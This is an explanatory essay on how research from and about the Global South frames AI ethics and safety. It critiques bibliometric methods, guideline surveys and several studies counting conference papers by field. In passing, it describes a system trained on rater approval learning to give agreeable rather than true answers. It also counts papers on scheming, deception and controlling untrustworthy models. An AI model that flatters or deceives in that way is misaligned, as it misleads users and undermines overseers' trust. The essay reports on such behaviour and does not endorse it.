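# How Research in the Global South Frames AI Ethics and Alignment

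## How can one tell which AI risks a body of research emphasises?

The common impression is that researchers in different parts of the world emphasise different risks from artificial intelligence (AI). On this view, the companies that build the most capable systems, and the institutes that test them, write a great deal about misuse by criminals or hostile states and about systems that escape human control. Researchers in Indonesia, India, Africa and Latin America are thought to write more about surveillance, the poorly paid work behind AI systems, languages that the systems handle badly, and dependence on foreign companies. This impression is hard to check because it concerns hundreds or thousands of papers taken together, so somebody has to choose the papers, choose the words to look for, and decide what a high count means.

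### The fields and their vocabulary

AI ethics is research on harms that AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions nobody is accountable for. *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?* (Radiya-Dixit and Christin, 2025) defines it more broadly, as a field of knowledge and policy that examines the ethical, social and political underpinnings of AI. Wrongful arrest is a typical concern. One interviewee, a Black Brazilian called Diego in the paper, described how police use of facial recognition at a New Year celebration in Copacabana led to unlawful arrests.

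AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI, though many writers use the term more narrowly for work on misuse, misalignment and loss of control of highly capable systems. A typical worry is that a chatbot could help someone with no training in biology make a dangerous pathogen. AI alignment, which most researchers treat as part of safety, is work on making a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. For example, if a developer rewards a system whenever human raters like its answers, the system may learn to give agreeable answers instead of true ones. Alignment researchers study how that happens and how to prevent it.

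Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The worry specific to them is that they will gain a new ability, such as finding software flaws faster than the owners can fix them, before anyone has prepared for it. Much of the safety literature on these models concerns catastrophic risk, meaning very large harm from AI, up to human extinction.

The borders between these fields depend a lot on habit. An algorithm that wrongly cuts off welfare payments to thousands of families does serious harm, but papers about it usually appear under "ethics" and seldom under "safety". A count of papers with the keyword "AI safety" therefore reflects how widely the term is used as well as how much interest there is in AI's dangers. Translation adds ambiguity, because Spanish *seguridad* and Portuguese *segurança* each cover both "safety" and "security".

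Researchers also differ in framing, meaning which harms they treat as the problem, who they think causes them and what they think would solve them. For example, Diego said the media framed the arrests as a failing of Brazilian police, who had used the wrong database and ought to learn from police departments in the United States. Diego himself blamed the technology and the decision to let police use it. Two papers arguing these opposite positions could have the same three keywords, "facial recognition", "police" and "Brazil".

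### "Global South" and the dispute over it

The Global South usually includes Africa; Latin America and the Caribbean; the Middle East and Asia, except Israel, Japan and South Korea; and Oceania, except Australia and New Zealand. Membership does not depend on the equator, since Australia is excluded and Mexico is often included. The American activist Carl Oglesby used the phrase in a 1969 essay against the Vietnam War. It became prominent in the 1980s, when the German politician Willy Brandt drew a line between rich and poor countries by output per person. Many people adopted it as a more polite replacement for "Third World" and "developing countries".

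Some scholars now use "Global South" as a lens that includes people anywhere whom colonialism or global capitalism has marginalised. In a brief for policymakers, *Moving Beyond the Term "Global South" in AI Ethics and Policy*, Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025) give the example of immigrants under surveillance in the United States alongside Muslim communities under surveillance in India. Sorting papers by their authors' countries cannot identify the South in this sense.

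For their longer study, Radiya-Dixit and Christin contacted 60 people who worked on both AI ethics and global politics. They interviewed 20 of them, in ten countries, for 30 to 60 minutes each, and compared their answers with what they had written online. The interviewees did not agree on a definition of "Global South". Some used it for a set of regions, others for low- and middle-income countries, and others for places with a colonial legacy. Radiya-Dixit and Christin identified four limitations of the term from these interviews.

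The term "Global South" lumps together countries with very unequal power. A South African at a government research organisation described how China shapes discussion of Africa's internet infrastructure by supplying the cables, while presenting itself as a fellow member of the South: "their Global South and our Global South is not the same". The term also hides divisions within countries. A Black Brazilian interviewee thought that Black Brazilians' experience was closer to that of lower castes in India than to that of São Paulo's white elites.

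The term also works as shorthand for "underdeveloped", in both AI research and AI law. An Ethiopian based in Europe recalled a panel whose moderator kept asking about regulation "in Africa", as if more than fifty independent states had a single policy. The term also suggests technological illiteracy, so that a harm like the Copacabana arrests looks like the fault of people who do not know how to use the tools. Finally, it implies that influence runs one way, with American and European firms selling and everybody else buying. An Indian researcher objected that vendors sell crime-prediction maps in India although satellite positioning does not reach many areas, so the maps are flawed and often cast suspicion on marginalised communities.

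Of the 20 interviewees, 18 had used the term "Global South" in their own public writing, only two of them in openly critical ways. The two who avoided it wrote "non-Western" or "developing countries". Several explained that reviewers and funders in rich countries recognise the phrase, and that a paper without it is easier to overlook. Some preferred "Majority World" or "Global Majority", which stress that these peoples are most of humanity. The South African interviewee replied that "Global Majority" is used mostly by scholars who have already moved north, and that nobody in her own research circles had adopted it. Radiya-Dixit and Christin expect any substitute to eventually acquire the same stereotypes. They see some value in "Global South" as a shared label for claiming funding or a seat at a negotiation, but advise writers who mean a specific place to name it.

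Twenty interviews cannot show how common these views are. All the participants spoke English, 15 held doctorates, and six worked at US institutions. The researchers found some of them through their own networks. The interviewees' online writing confirms that nearly all of them use the term, but the account of why they use it is based on what they said in the interviews.

The pressures that interviewees described can distort counts of papers by country. A Latin American interviewee, identified in the study as Gabriela, said that American researchers hardly ever mention that their work is about the United States, whereas she must name her country and explain why it matters to the Global South. She compared this to web addresses, where American sites simply use ".com". A search for country names will therefore find plenty of "local" research from Ecuador or Ghana but very little from California.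 Another interviewee said that reviewers used to ask him to include phrases such as "in South Africa" in his papers' titles but no longer do. A fall in the number of such titles would therefore not show whether the location of the research had changed.

### How a bibliometric study works

A bibliometric study is a statistical analysis of the authors, institutions, countries, keywords and citations in publication records. It can cover thousands of papers because researchers do not have to read them. *Charting the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Qiu, Cheng and Huang, 2025) follows the usual steps and shows how many choices researchers make before they count anything.

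They searched titles, abstracts and keywords for "artificial intelligen*" AND "ethic*", where the asterisk stands for any ending. They considered adding "moral*" and "responsible AI" but judged the first two terms to be enough for the core literature. This search misses any technical paper on alignment that has no word beginning with "ethic" in those fields, however dangerous the behaviour it describes. If safety then looks like a minor theme, the search string is part of the reason. Widening the string can bring in irrelevant papers, since "alignment" on its own also retrieves papers about DNA sequences and car wheels.

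The database came next. Qiu and colleagues used the Web of Science Core Collection, a subscription index of scholarly journals, for the years 2015 to 2025. They kept only records of the type "Article" and only those in English, which left 6,084. Both filters have consequences. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, and alignment researchers often post theirs online without a journal, so a filter for journal articles favours law, medicine, education and philosophy. (The yearly totals in the paper, 11 publications in 2017 and 84 in 2021, are hard to square with 6,084 overall. It is a better guide to the method than to the growth of the field.)

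Analysts then clean the data by removing duplicate records and merging different forms of one word. In VOSviewer, a widely used free program for mapping research fields, they do this with a thesaurus file, which lists each unwanted form beside its replacement. *VOSviewer Manual* (van Eck and Waltman, 2020) gives "behavior" and "behaviour" as a pair to merge, and "conclusion" as a word to drop. These changes are harmless, but merging "caste" into "discrimination" would remove from the map any trace that Indian authors had written about caste.

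After cleaning, the program counts how many papers carry each keyword. The analyst can use only the keywords that authors chose or add "Keywords Plus", which Web of Science generates from the titles of the works a paper cites. Keywords Plus can mislead here, because a Kenyan paper that cites mostly American work will get its added keywords mostly from American titles.

Most keywords occur only once or twice, so the analyst sets a minimum number of occurrences and discards keywords that fall below it. Griffith University Library's *VOSviewer workbook* (2023) tells students to accept the default of five. If four papers in a collection use the keyword "caste", the program deletes it at that threshold, and a reader of the map cannot tell that any paper mentioned caste. Inconsistent wording makes such losses more likely. If four papers use "caste", three others use "casteism" and four more use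 "Dalit" (a name for the castes once called untouchable), eleven papers deal with the subject but none of the three keywords reaches the threshold. Gorlaeus Library's *Creating an overview of topics* warns VOSviewer users that they may lose very specific words at this step, and terms for local injustices are often very specific.

### Co-word analysis and the association strength

To find themes, analysts look at which keywords appear in the same papers, a method called co-word analysis. Raw counts of shared papers mislead, because a common keyword shares papers with nearly everything. VOSviewer corrects for this with a measure called the association strength, which van Eck and Waltman (2009), in *VOSviewer*, define as

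c_ij / (w_i × w_j)

Here c_ij is the number of papers that have both keywords, i and j, and w_i and w_j are the numbers of papers that have each. (Some analysts instead let w stand for a keyword's total number of co-occurrences with all other keywords. The count of papers seems to be the more popular choice.)

Suppose that 200 papers in a collection have the keyword "privacy", 50 have "data protection", and 40 have both. The association strength is 40 / (200 × 50) = 0.004. If 100 papers have "education" and 40 of these also have "privacy", the overlap is the same, but the association strength is 40 / (200 × 100) = 0.002. This is half as large because two fifths of the education papers have the keyword "privacy", compared with four fifths of the data-protection papers.

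Association strength is easier to interpret when one knows the size of the collection. If two keywords are unrelated, one would expect them to appear together by chance in w_i × w_j / N papers, where N is the number of papers in the collection. Dividing the actual overlap by this expected overlap gives N times the association strength. In a collection of 1,000 papers, the expected overlap between "privacy" and "data protection" is 10 papers and the actual overlap is 40, four times as many. For "privacy" and "education", the expected overlap is 20 and the actual overlap is 40, twice as many.

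This comparison with chance is why van Eck and Waltman (2009), in *How to Normalize Co-Occurrence Data?*, prefer the association strength to the more popular cosine, which is c_ij divided by the square root of w_i × w_j. Two more invented pairs show how much the two measures can differ.

| Keyword pair (1,000 papers in all) | Papers with each | Papers with both | Association strength | Actual overlap ÷ chance overlap | Cosine |
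|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| privacy, data protection | 200, 50 | 40 | 0.004 | 4 | 0.40 |
| privacy, education | 200, 100 | 40 | 0.002 | 2 | 0.28 |
| algorithm, governance | 500, 500 | 250 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.50 |
| caste, hiring | 20, 20 | 4 | 0.010 | 10 | 0.20 |

"Algorithm" and "governance" have the highest cosine in the table, although they appear together exactly as often as chance predicts. The lowest cosine is for "caste" and "hiring", which appear together ten times as often as chance predicts. An analyst who used the cosine would be inclined to report the pair of common, general words and miss the specific connection between caste and hiring.

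Association strength can be very high for keywords that rarely occur. If two keywords each occur in two papers and share one, their association strength is 0.25, or 250 times chance, because of a single paper. The minimum-occurrence threshold helps exclude such pairs. It also deletes "caste", but lowering it lets in noise. Merging related words before the count keeps some rare topics with less noise.

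The program then draws the map by choosing keyword positions that minimise the sum, over all pairs, of the association strength times the squared distance between the two keywords. *A Comparison of Two Techniques for Bibliometric Mapping* (van Eck, Waltman and colleagues, 2010) adds the condition that the average distance between keywords must equal one, because otherwise the sum would be smallest with every keyword on a single spot. Strongly associated keywords end up close together, and the size of a keyword's circle usually reflects how often it occurs.

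Finally, the program sorts the keywords into clusters, which analysts usually present as the themes of the field. Each keyword can belong to only one cluster, so "privacy" must go with either data protection or education, even if authors discuss it in both settings. Raising a setting called resolution produces more clusters. In the manual, van Eck and Waltman recommend trying several values and keeping the one that suits the purpose. A statement such as "research in this country has five main themes" therefore partly reflects the settings someone chose, and a person also names each theme after looking at its cluster.

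Qiu and colleagues used another program, CiteSpace, which gives two scores for the quality of a clustering. By its conventions, a modularity above 0.3 and a silhouette above 0.7 are good. Both scores measure how cleanly the clusters separate, but a well-separated cluster may still be trivial. The three authors interpreted their clusters by going back to the content of influential papers. Gorlaeus Library, in *Limitations*, advises users to treat VOSviewer's maps mainly as qualitative indications rather than measurements, and to record the search query, database, date and every setting. Without that record, nobody can tell whether two maps differ because the literatures do.

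### How a guideline survey works

Governments, companies, professional bodies and charities have published many documents that set out principles for AI. A guideline survey collects these documents and counts the principles in them.

The surveyors first decide which documents qualify, including which years and languages to cover and whether binding laws or company blog posts count. They search the web and official sites, because bibliographic databases hold few such documents, and follow references from one document to the next. They record who issued each document and where. Coders then read the text, mark each passage that states a principle, and assign it to a category from a shared list called the codebook. If a passage fits no category, they add one or broaden an existing one. The result is a grid with a row for each document, a column for each principle, and a one or a zero in every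 cell.

Coders constantly have to stretch their categories because institutions use different words. Among the best-known documents described by Qiu and colleagues, the European Union's guidelines list "technical robustness and safety" as one of seven requirements, China's ethical norms highlight fairness, privacy and security, and the US Department of Defense's principles include "governability". A coder has to decide whether safety and security are one category or two, and whether governability belongs with safety, with human oversight or by itself. Institutions appear to agree on a few broad principles when the codebook is short, while a longer codebook reveals more of their differences but leaves each principle appearing in fewer documents.

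Careful surveyors have two people code the same documents separately and measure how well they agree. When a principle is rare, a simple percentage of agreement makes the coding look more reliable than it is. If two coders each find "solidarity" in 20 of 100 documents, but only 12 of those documents are the same, they agree on those 12 and on the 72 where neither found it, or 84 per cent of the time. If they had marked documents at random at the same rates, they would still have agreed on 68 per cent (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this purpose, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible: (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, which most researchers would call moderate. Principles peculiar to one region tend to be rare in a worldwide collection, so their counts tend to be the least reliable.

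A systematic review of papers differs from a survey of guidelines, although the two can look similar. Reviewers start from a narrow question and decide in advance which kinds of studies to include. They search bibliographic databases, screen what they find, extract the results or arguments, and usually judge how sound each study is. A guideline, which has no results to extract or experiment to assess, records what an institution was willing to endorse in public. That may differ greatly from what researchers in the same country study or what its officials enforce. Countries that regulate AI through ordinary privacy or labour law, and never issue a statement of principles, are missing from a guideline survey. Such a survey also gives a document the same score for "privacy" whether it covers the subject in a sentence or a chapter.

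### Where the counts mislead

Bibliometric analyses can miss papers from the Global South. Nunkoo and Thelwall (2025), in *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT*, cite earlier studies to support the claim that bibliometric databases tend to favour English-language publications and the Global North in general. The size of the gap varies by country and subject, and they give no figure for AI research. A Brazilian article in Portuguese can be left out at several stages. Its journal may be absent from the main databases and indexed only regionally, for example in SciELO. If a database does include the article, the analyst may limit the search to English, as Qiu and colleagues did, and as Nunkoo and Thelwall did when they collected research from Mauritius. If the article passes that filter, the mapping software may be unable to process it, since VOSviewer's *Highlights*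 page describes term extraction from titles and abstracts as a feature for English-language text.

The June 2026 version of VOSviewer can now draw keyword maps from OpenAlex, an open index that requires no subscription to a commercial database. However, better coverage does not help an analyst find papers in other languages if the search string is in English.

The missing papers are unlikely to be a random sample. An author writing in Bahasa Indonesia for a local law journal probably has different readers and problems in mind than a colleague writing in English for an international one. If so, the remaining papers make a country's researchers seem to share more concerns with the rest of the world than they do.

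Even with complete coverage, one would have to decide what makes a paper "Indonesian" or "African". Databases record where authors work, so most analysts sort by that. Nunkoo and Thelwall took every article from 2015 to 2021 with at least one author at an institution in Mauritius, which gave them 1,566 after they removed those with the shortest abstracts. Such a collection will include papers unrelated to Mauritius and omit papers about it by people who work elsewhere. Hakim, the Ethiopian researcher who recalled the panel on African regulation, works in Europe and would count as European. Sorting by subject instead would include foreign researchers who write about Africa and miss Africans who write about mathematics or AI in general.

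The confusion between where authors work and whose research they describe is worst with bibliometric studies. Qiu, Cheng and Huang work at Zhejiang University in China, but they mapped English-language literature worldwide, and the institutions at the top of their list are the University of London, Oxford and Harvard. Their themes therefore don't show Chinese priorities. Studies by authors in Indonesia or Brazil often have the same design, so a reader who wants to know what Indonesians or Brazilians emphasise has to check whose papers were included before drawing conclusions from the map.

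Lastly, how often a risk appears in research is a poor measure of its priority, partly because funders influence what gets studied. Ayanda, a South African academic interviewed by Radiya-Dixit and Christin, said that researchers who take grants from foreign development agencies have to work on whatever the agency wants, and that local funders would approach a topic such as AI and climate differently. Counting citations does not solve the problem. Nunkoo and Thelwall had ChatGPT score each article in their sample for its value to Mauritius, and the scores had almost no correlation with citation counts. This evidence is only suggestive, because ChatGPT was given only titles and abstracts, and its accuracy at the task is unknown. The higher-scoring articles also tended to mention Mauritius or one of its main industries, so the scores may partly reflect those words. Still, there is no obvious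 reason to expect worldwide citation counts to reflect what one small country needs.

The answer also depends on whether "emphasis" means the most common topic or the most distinctive one. In a hypothetical set of 300 Indian papers and 6,000 from elsewhere, "privacy" appears in 30 per cent of both groups, while "caste" appears in 4 per cent of the Indian papers (12) and 0.1 per cent of the others (6). Ranking by frequency puts privacy above caste in both groups, but the Indian papers are forty times as likely as the others to mention caste. An author can therefore make Indian research look ordinary or exceptional by choosing which result to report.

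Counting the papers that mention a risk doesn't show what their authors think about it. A paper with the keyword "existential risk" may argue that AI could end humanity, or that talk of extinction distracts from the workers and minorities AI already harms. Someone has to read the papers to tell which. A small team can do this for a random sample of a hundred papers, with two coders and a codebook that records each author's position as well as the topic.

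## Who publishes research on AI ethics and safety, and what does it study?

Researchers have counted AI ethics papers by region several times, and Europe and North America were far ahead each time. In one of the earlier counts, *Ethical, legal, social, and economic (ELSE) implications of artificial intelligence* (Benefo, Tingler and colleagues, 2022) analysed 1,028 records from 1991 to 2020, apparently from Web of Science. Europe produced 46 per cent of them, North America 33 per cent, Africa 1.8 per cent and South America 1.4 per cent.

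Africa had about 17 per cent of the world's people in 2020, so its researchers published roughly a tenth of what its population would suggest. South America, with 5 to 6 per cent, published about a quarter of its proportionate share. Both continents publish relatively little in most sciences, so population is a demanding standard. Africa's low share of AI ethics papers could mean that its researchers care less about the subject, or that there are fewer of them. We would need to compare that share with Africa's share of all AI research to tell which.

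Benefo and colleagues also sorted the records by discipline. They counted 350 in computer science, 322 in the humanities and social sciences, and only 23 in the agricultural sciences, although farming employs a large part of the workforce in much of Africa and South Asia.

Abdullah Hasan Safir and colleagues studied the institutions behind nearly 6,000 AI ethics publications from 1960 to 2024, according to *Global South voices ‘marginalised in AI Ethics’* (2025), a news item from Gates Cambridge, the scholarship programme that funds Safir. Of the 50 institutions that published the most, 44 were in Europe or North America, four in Australia and two in Asia. None was in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East or North Africa.

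A ranking like this makes research look more concentrated than it is. If a hundred African universities had published three papers each, they would have produced 300 papers, or 5 per cent of the total, and quite possibly none of them would have made the top 50. But Safir and colleagues care mostly about influence, and large groups matter for that. They argue that experts in the Global North establish their own authority by citing and collaborating with one another.

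### The newest counts

The largest recent count is by Tararina, Gorshkova and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and social dynamics in artificial intelligence and society*. In March 2025 they searched Web of Science and its main commercial rival, Scopus, for English-language articles and reviews published since 2020. They kept 10,500 records from Web of Science and 9,860 from Scopus. The yearly total more than doubled between 2023 and 2024 in both databases, reaching 4,296 in Web of Science. Benefo and colleagues had predicted that output would pass 750 papers a year by the end of the decade. (The two numbers are not strictly comparable, since Tararina and colleagues also searched for phrases such as "social impact".)

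Tararina and colleagues rank countries but give no regional shares. In Web of Science, they report 9,291 "articles" for the United States, 4,851 for China and 2,855 for Spain. These add up to 16,997, far more than the 10,500 records, so the figures almost certainly count authors, with a paper by four Americans counting four times. The Web of Science papers had 5.17 authors on average, or about 54,000 author appearances in total. If so, the United States had about 17 per cent of these appearances and China about 9 per cent. The same calculation for Scopus gives about 14 per cent for the United States and 6 per cent each for the United Kingdom and China. These shares use a different unit from the earlier 33 per cent for North America, so the lower figures don't show that American dominance has faded.

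Spain's figure looks wrong for another reason: one search term was "moral*", and Moral is a Spanish surname. If the Web of Science search covered authors' names, it probably included AI papers on any subject by people called Moral. Spain's figure is 2,855 in Web of Science but only 803 in Scopus, and the University of Granada ranks fourth in Web of Science but outside the top ten in Scopus. Serafín Moral-García, a Granada computer scientist who works on classification algorithms, is prominent in the Web of Science collaboration network but not in the Scopus one. The Technical University of Munich may also owe its second place in Web of Science to irrelevant papers, since the top-ranked author there is X. X. Zhu, a Munich specialist in satellite imagery.

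The broad pattern is more trustworthy because it appears in both databases. The United States publishes the most, and the United Kingdom and China are among the other large producers. The National University of Singapore is the only Asian institution among the leaders in either database, and none of the leaders is African or Latin American. Totals for the "Global South" can also mislead, because the term usually includes China, which publishes a lot. The total could be large even if Africa and Latin America published nothing.

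India publishes a lot, but its papers in Scopus averaged 7.5 citations, compared with 13.3 for American papers and 28.2 for British ones. Tararina and colleagues suggest that Indian universities have expanded their AI programmes faster than their international contacts, a plausible explanation that they did not test.

A smaller Brazilian count, *Ética e Inteligência Artificial* (Rocha, Andrade and Santos, 2026), published in a University of Brasília journal, gives a somewhat different ranking. It covers 504 Scopus documents from 2015 to 2022. The United States had 146 (29 per cent), the United Kingdom 63 (12.5 per cent), Germany 49 (10 per cent), Finland 40 (8 per cent) and China 21 (4 per cent). Rocha and colleagues remark on how little Latin America, Africa and Central Asia appear. The 45 countries in their clusters include only two from Latin America (Brazil and Mexico) and four from Africa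 (Egypt, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa).

Finland has almost twice as many papers as China in Rocha and colleagues' sample, probably because of how they searched. They looked for set phrases such as "AI ethics" and "AI accountability", which favours countries whose researchers have adopted those labels. Their printed search string also requires a Portuguese phrase alongside its English equivalent. That would return almost no papers, so they presumably ran a different search. Their keyword map omits rare local terms because it shows only the 143 keywords, out of 3,092, that occurred at least five times.

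### Whose data the papers use

A paper's author and its data may come from different countries, as when an American studies Kenya or a researcher in Kenya uses American data. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) examined this for FAccT, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. FAccT is the leading venue for research on AI fairness, and Safir later presented his findings there. WEIRD is a psychologists' acronym for "Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich, and Democratic", which describes the people on whom most psychological experiments have been done.

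Septiandri and colleagues reviewed all 416 FAccT papers from 2018 to 2022 and found 128 that used data about people from identifiable countries. In 84 per cent of these, all the people were from Western countries, and in 63 per cent they were all from the United States. Nine papers, or 7 per cent, used only non-Western data, and the other 9 per cent mixed the two. The corresponding non-Western share at CHI, a large conference on how people use computers, was 18 per cent. The study uses the political scientist Samuel Huntington's definition of "Western", which excludes Latin America, Japan and South Korea. The nine papers could therefore include some on rich Asian countries, so the share devoted to the Global South may be lower than 7 per cent.

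They also compared each country's share of the papers with its share of the world's population. The United States' share of the papers was 10.85 times its share of the population. For India, which had eight papers, the ratio was 0.20.

Much of this comes from convenience. Seventy per cent of the papers relied entirely on existing datasets, which let researchers test a new fairness method without recruiting participants. The most popular were Adult Income, taken from the US census (23 papers), COMPAS, a set of records of American defendants scored for their risk of reoffending (21), and a set of German credit applicants (13). Researchers who ran their own interviews and surveys had slightly more varied participants, though the difference was too small to rule out chance.

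The 128 papers are less than a third of the total because Septiandri and colleagues had to leave out philosophical and legal essays, papers without human data, and datasets whose countries nobody could identify. The four researchers come from Indonesia, Cyprus, Iran and Italy, but all worked at Nokia Bell Labs in Cambridge, so their paper would be British in a count by institution.

### What the safety and ethics papers are about

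*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) has the most detailed evidence on what AI ethics and safety research studies. Mírian Silva did the work in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, on a fellowship from the group Black in AI Safety & Ethics. Serena Oduro works at Data & Society, a research institute in New York. They started from the Jamaican writer Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he stood for all of humanity. They reasoned that if AI safety has inherited this habit, its researchers will describe harm to some people as catastrophe and harm to Black people as "bias". They derived three expectations from this and stated what results would count against each.

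Silva and Oduro collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three cover language processing, and three, including FAccT, cover ethics and society. The two researchers then had language models code the papers in two stages.

In the first stage, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sorted each paper into one of four classes: ethics, meaning work on harm to people and groups; safety, meaning only work on the dangers of highly capable systems; the reliability and explanation of ordinary models; and everything else. It put doubtful cases in ethics or safety, because the second stage could remove papers but not restore them. This left 8,374 papers.

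In the second stage, a later version of the same model used a prompt of about 4,100 words to classify ethics or safety as a side note, a joint aim or the main aim of each paper. Silva and Oduro discarded the papers where it was a side note, which left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. The model also recorded each paper's main subject, its methods and evidence, whether the abstract mentioned harm to people, and how it treated race.

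Gemma 4, a model from another family, coded samples of the same papers as a check on the labels. The two models agreed 85 per cent of the time on whether a paper was more than a side note, and equally often on whether its abstract mentioned harm to people. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.46 for the side-note test and 0.70 for mentions of harm. Kappa was lower for the side-note test because most papers passed it, so two models answering at random at their usual rates would have agreed about 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for mentions of harm. On whether a paper named Black communities, kappa was 0.91.

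One of the two researchers then reviewed 131 labels on which the models disagreed, and agreed with the original label in 96 cases. This check is useful but limited, because the reviewer co-wrote the study and nobody looked for papers that both models had got wrong.

Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent), with the steepest rise from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, but their share stayed between roughly 5 and 7 per cent because the conferences themselves were growing. A count that merges the two fields would hide this difference. For example, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) has a single category of "responsible AI" papers at leading conferences, which rose by only 28.8 per cent between 2023 and 2024, from 992 to 1,278.

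Silva and Oduro found that the two fields also differ in their methods. A paper can use more than one, so the percentages below do not add up to 100.

| Share of papers | Safety (2,182) | Ethics (4,226) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract mentions harm to people or groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Uses automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analyses the inside of a model | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Designs attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
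| Studies people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Uses evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Uses evidence from audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Three subjects account for 72 per cent of the safety papers: interpretability, or working out how a model does what it does (761 papers); red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses (422); and alignment training (398). Silva and Oduro counted only 28 papers, or 1.3 per cent, on catastrophic risk. Of these, 14 were on scheming and deception, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, two on controlling untrustworthy models and one on biological risk.

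Fairness and discrimination form the largest group of subjects in ethics, with 1,778 papers, and privacy alone has 949. Global South and decolonial perspectives are the main subject of 42 papers, or 1 per cent, labour and data work of 58, and surveillance and policing of 27. People often associate these three subjects with researchers in the Global South, and together they make up 3 per cent of ethics papers at these conferences.

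### Which of these results hold up

Safety research has grown, but the size of the increase depends on how it is defined. Silva and Oduro's first-stage counts were 1.5 to 2 percentage points above their final counts in every year, which implies a rise from about 2 per cent of papers to about 8 per cent. That is roughly a fourfold increase, whereas the final counts show a thirteenfold one. Part of the rise also comes from a coding rule that classed attacks on narrow image-recognition models as reliability research but attacks on language models as safety research. As researchers moved from image models to language models, similar work would have moved into the safety category.

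The contrast between 11 and 78 per cent depends partly on definitions. Silva and Oduro defined ethics as research on harm to people, so a high figure was to be expected. They also told the model not to count a mention of catastrophic risk or "harmful content" alone as harm to people, so an abstract about preventing human extinction could be classified as mentioning no harm to anyone. Still, most safety researchers describe what a model does without saying who might suffer from it. Even among red-teaming papers, only 22 per cent of abstracts mention harm to people or groups, and among interpretability papers only 2 per cent do.

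The count of 28 papers on catastrophic risk understates the field's interest in the subject. It leaves out 113 papers on scalable oversight (how people can supervise systems that outperform them), 37 on the theory of agents and 3 on models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. Adding these gives 181 papers, or 8 per cent. Including alignment training would bring the share to 27 per cent, although much of that work aims at ordinary good behaviour. Silva and Oduro also excluded workshops, preprints and company reports, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears. Their claim that direct tests of the most feared dangers are rare in the main programmes of these conferences is better supported.

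None of the 2,182 safety papers names Black or African-diaspora communities in its abstract. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this too is partly a result of their rules, which classify papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless they treat it mainly as a problem of frontier safety. They therefore looked at where the 254 papers with a substantial focus on race were published. The three ethics conferences published 139 of them, or 55 per cent, although they publish only 2.5 per cent of all the papers. The four machine-learning conferences published 30, although they publish 76.5 per cent of all the papers. This is the study's most secure finding on race, because it does not depend on whether the model labelled a paper "ethics" or "safety". It is also not very surprising, since a conference on fairness attracts papers about discrimination.

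The wording of the abstracts is better evidence for Silva and Oduro's argument. Only 3 of the 254 abstracts describe racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Some of the others concern safety measures, such as filters against toxic language that work badly for speakers of African American English. Even these abstracts present the problem as one of ethics, although there was an obvious reason to call it a failure of safety.

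Research on harm to Black communities is far more likely than safety research to use data from participants, deployed systems or audits. Of the 77 papers that name these communities, 21 per cent use data from participants, 19 per cent deployed systems and 14 per cent audits. Together, that is at most 54 per cent of the papers, so Silva and Oduro overstate the case when they say that this research is built from the kinds of evidence that safety researchers neglect.

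The models were given only titles and abstracts, so all these figures reflect what authors chose to mention there. A paper with a chapter on Brazil would not count as being about Brazil if its abstract didn't mention the country.

The results are least informative about regions. Silva and Oduro studied race, and many of the people their study concerns are Black Americans, while most Indians and Indonesians fall outside its main focus. They did not record where authors work, so their data don't show how many of the 42 papers on Global South and decolonial perspectives came from the Global South. The number also understates research about those countries, because each paper is counted under one main subject. A study of how badly a speech recogniser handles Swahili, for example, would probably be counted under unequal quality of service. Few papers at these conferences appear to make the Global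 South their explicit theme, but this doesn't mean that researchers in Africa or Latin America neglect it, since many of them publish elsewhere.

### How far apart the two fields are

Silva and Oduro compared what safety and ethics researchers write, while *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examines how often the two groups write together. Roytburg and Miller took 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept those that matched a list of safety or ethics keywords, and had a language model remove the irrelevant ones. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both.

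Roytburg and Miller's definition of safety is much broader than Silva and Oduro's because it includes general robustness and explanation. Silva and Oduro checked 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, and found that the first stage of their own classification had put only 27 per cent in that category. The match for ethics papers was 81 per cent. Researchers thus agree fairly well on what AI ethics is but poorly on what AI safety is, so any claim about which field is larger depends on the definition of safety.

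Roytburg and Miller drew a network connecting authors who had written a paper together, leaving out people with only one paper. In this network, 83.1 per cent of the connections joined people in the same field. Combined with their separate figures for each field, this means that out of every 100 connections, about 47 joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers and 17 joined one of each. If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about 51 of the 100 would have joined people in the same field, so the preference for one's own field is strong.

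However, 2,328 of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers (51 per cent) had written papers that matched keywords from both fields. The percentages are consistent only if every connection is within safety, within ethics, or between the two, which leaves no separate group for these mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller must have either left them out or assigned each to one field. If they left them out, their measure of the distance between the fields excludes the authors whose work spans both.

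Their claim that the link between the fields is fragile is weaker. They found that the best-connected 5 per cent of authors accounted for 88.1 per cent of the shortest co-author chains from safety researchers to ethics researchers. But when they randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the same authors, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. Almost any network of scientists depends on a few prolific people, and this one would too, whether or not the two fields were estranged.

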